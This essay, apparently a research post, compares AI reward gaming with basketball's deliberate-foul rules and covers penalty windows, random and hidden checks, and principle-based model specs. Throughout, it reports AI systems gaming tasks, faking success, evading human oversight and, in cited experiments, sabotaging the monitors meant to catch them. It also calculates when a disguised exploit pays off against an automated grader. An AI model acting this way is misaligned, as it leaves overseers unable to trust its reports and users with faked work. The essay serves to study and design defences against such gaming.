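Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers working with them. Some systems got around human oversight of a physical task, and one sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. Few designers would have thought to forbid that video-game trick. Because the collection consists of surprising cases, it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

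An AI system that can use a different exploit inside the window a patch covers has less need to move the old one outside it. Because AI systems have a variety of exploits available, they are more likely than basketball teams to switch exploits and less likely to concentrate the old one just outside the window.

A system won't necessarily use other exploits just because they are available. When a defence blocked one exploit, most of the models in Thaman's tests seem not to have switched to another. Designers can also give models an honest alternative to gaming. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models in the data-entry setting to skip any task they couldn't do, gaming fell below 3% in every model except Grok, where it fell to 7%. This approach worked less well in the programming settings. Across all three settings, it clearly helped only the OpenAI and xAI models.

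Weak evidence suggests that models find more exploits when they reason more. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested at two levels of reasoning effort gamed more at the higher level, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as often without reasoning as with it, so some of this behaviour seems more automatic than planned.

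### How far a penalty spreads

The two-minute rule changes the penalty for an off-ball foul in the eleventh minute of a quarter. It doesn't make a coach any less willing to foul in the fifth, unless he takes the rule as a sign that the league disapproves of the tactic. In a neural network, the same parameters produce behaviour at every step, so training that makes cheating less likely at step 35 can also make it less likely at step 25, even though cheating there still earns reward.

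When this spread happens, it should usually be strongest in the situations most like the penalised ones, which are often those just outside the window. In an invented example, a system cheats at 12% of steps before the patch. After the patch, it cheats at 0% of steps inside the window, 5% just before the window and 10% early in the run. This pattern is the reverse of boundary concentration and resembles the fall in crime on the streets around the Jersey City hot spots.

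Any improvement outside the window may not last, because the reward there still favours cheating and further training can teach the system to distinguish cases inside the window from those outside it. There may also be no improvement at all, as when Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on dilemmas much like those in their test. According to OpenAI, such failures can happen because a model produces the right outputs in training for reasons its developers didn't intend, then behaves differently in new situations.

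Carry-over can also be harmful. After reinforcement learning for reasoning, gaming rose on average in all but one of the eight settings, not just in the programming ones. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also cite experiments in which rewarding certain exploits led models to worse behaviour, including sabotage of the oversight meant to catch them. If a patch leaves an exploit unpenalized outside its window, training keeps rewarding it there and the damage may spread to other behaviour, whereas an NBA coach who gets away with a foul at 2:01 learns only that the foul works.

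### Who reacts

A team targeted by Hack-a-Shaq can respond. It can take the poor shooter off the floor, as the Knicks did with Mitchell Robinson, or foul the other team's poor shooters in return, as Golden State and Portland did to each other in 2016. The shooter can also practise, but being targeted doesn't guarantee he will improve. Robinson's free-throw percentage fell in the season after Boston targeted him.

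Teams might also hold back out of respect for an opponent or concern for their reputation, but there is little evidence of this. When the Knicks prepared to face Robinson in October 2026, after his move to Boston, Daily Knicks described them as "taking the high road", but their coach, Mike Brown, gave more practical reasons. Asked whether he would have Robinson fouled, he first said "Maybe", then said the strategy was better kept for the playoffs or later in the season. He wanted to see whether his normal defence could stop Boston. Dislike of the strategy alone isn't much of a restraint either, since Gregg Popovich hated it and used it anyway.

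During a training run, there is no opposing team to counter gaming outside the window, so the gaming is more likely to persist in AI than in basketball. But designers can change the reward between runs. The NBA took more than 18 years to get from Don Nelson's fouls on Dennis Rodman to the 2016 rule. A developer who finds an exploit can correct the reward and restart training the next day from a copy of the model that never learned it, whereas coaches can't unlearn a tactic.

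Revising a rule quickly helps only with gaming that somebody notices. A team that gives up points to a hacking strategy can see the loss on the scoreboard and complain to the league. A user who receives an invented summary of an article may never find out, and the score the designers are watching goes up.

### Hidden and random boundaries

If people game a rule because they know its boundary, the rule-maker could keep the boundary secret. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) worked out when the benefits of such secrecy outweigh its drawbacks in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*.

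In one model, a worker has two tasks and the employer wants effort on both. One task is easier, but only the worker knows which. If the employer pays the same for each, the worker does only the easier one. The employer can instead commit to tossing a coin after the work is done and paying more for whichever task the coin selects. A worker who has neglected one task risks earning little, so a cautious worker does some of both.

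Take the simplest case, where only the selected task earns any pay. If the harder task costs λ times as much effort as the easier one, the pay rate is β and *r* measures the worker's dislike of risk, the gap between the two efforts is

(ln λ) / (*r*β),

provided the worker does some of each. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, the model gives:

| Dislike of risk (*r*) | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
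|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The coin toss doesn't change the behavior of a worker who cares only about average pay. It also costs the employer money, because people who dislike risk want higher wages for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open scheme is better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker isn't cautious enough, or if the employer has too little need for balanced effort.

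Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which puts an AI system in the top row of the table, so uncertainty alone won't make it cautious. A random boundary can still deter cheating, but only by lowering the average reward for it. If the designers of the 40-step run secretly drew ten penalised steps afresh for every run, each step would have a 25% chance of carrying the penalty. Seeing a clock would no longer help the system avoid the penalised steps, so it couldn't move its cheating to just outside them. It would stop cheating everywhere if the penalty were above 4 points and cheat everywhere if it were below.

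This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but it suggests where random windows would be useful. If steps are easy to check, the designers should check all of them. If checking needs an expensive human reviewer, random checks on a quarter of the steps with a large penalty can do better than checks on the same ten steps every time. Random checks don't suit an act that is sometimes legitimate, because the penalty would also fall on honest behaviour. Unlike a worker, the system doesn't need extra pay for the risk, although erratic penalties may slow its learning.

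The draw has to change from run to run. A secret but fixed boundary offers little protection, because a system can find it from the rewards alone over thousands of runs.

A league could hardly do any of this. Referees have to announce the penalty when they call the foul, so the first call would often reveal that quarter's boundary. A secret draw could also decide a playoff game, and the losing team would have reason to feel cheated. The draw would affect teams unequally too, because by Skinner's argument the uncertainty would deter a leading team more than a trailing one. A training run has no opponent who could lose a game because of an unlucky draw.

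### Principles instead of detailed rules

Vague standards work a little like hidden boundaries, because people who can't tell exactly where the line is may stay well away from it. Ederer and colleagues mention legal scholars who make this case for tax rules and contracts. In October 2026 OpenAI moved partly toward vaguer standards, a change that resembles the choice between the NBA's clock and FIBA's "legitimate basketball play".

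Apart from its introduction, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consisted of direct instructions to the model. In March 2026 OpenAI defended explicit rules because they make behaviour predictable and give people something definite to criticise. It called "Be honest" a good value but not "a complete decision procedure", and argued that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable. It also conceded that some rules were no longer needed. For example, earlier models had to be advised to show their work before answering a hard calculation, but newer ones learned this in training.

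The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations that their instructions "don't explicitly address". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company dropped most of its rules on style. Most of the remaining rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection.

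*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the Model Spec and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz still sees rules of action in the new version, whereas Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* puts more weight on character. But he points to two passages that bear directly on gaming. One is a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. The other tells the model not to get around a restriction by delegating the act or doing it indirectly. This second passage rules out substitution in general, so it covers substitutes that nobody has listed.

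A written principle has no effect until a model is trained to follow it, and both companies say their models may fall short of what they have written. Training usually needs a score, which can reintroduce a boundary for the model to exploit. OpenAI measures how well its models follow the Spec by having an automated grader read each response with the Spec among its instructions. If developers trained a model on such grades, it would learn what the grader accepts, much as players learn which fouls a referee won't call.

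A vague rule would then deter gaming less than it does with people. Suppose an honest answer always earns 6 points, while a disguised exploit earns 10 if the grader accepts it and nothing if it doesn't. If the grader accepts 70% of these exploits, they average 7 points. A cautious taxpayer might still prefer the safe 6, but training on average reward favours the exploit whenever the acceptance rate is above 60%. Developers can at least measure that rate before training starts. OpenAI checked its grading criteria against sample responses that people had labelled as compliant or not, and a developer could build a similar sample from disguised exploits.
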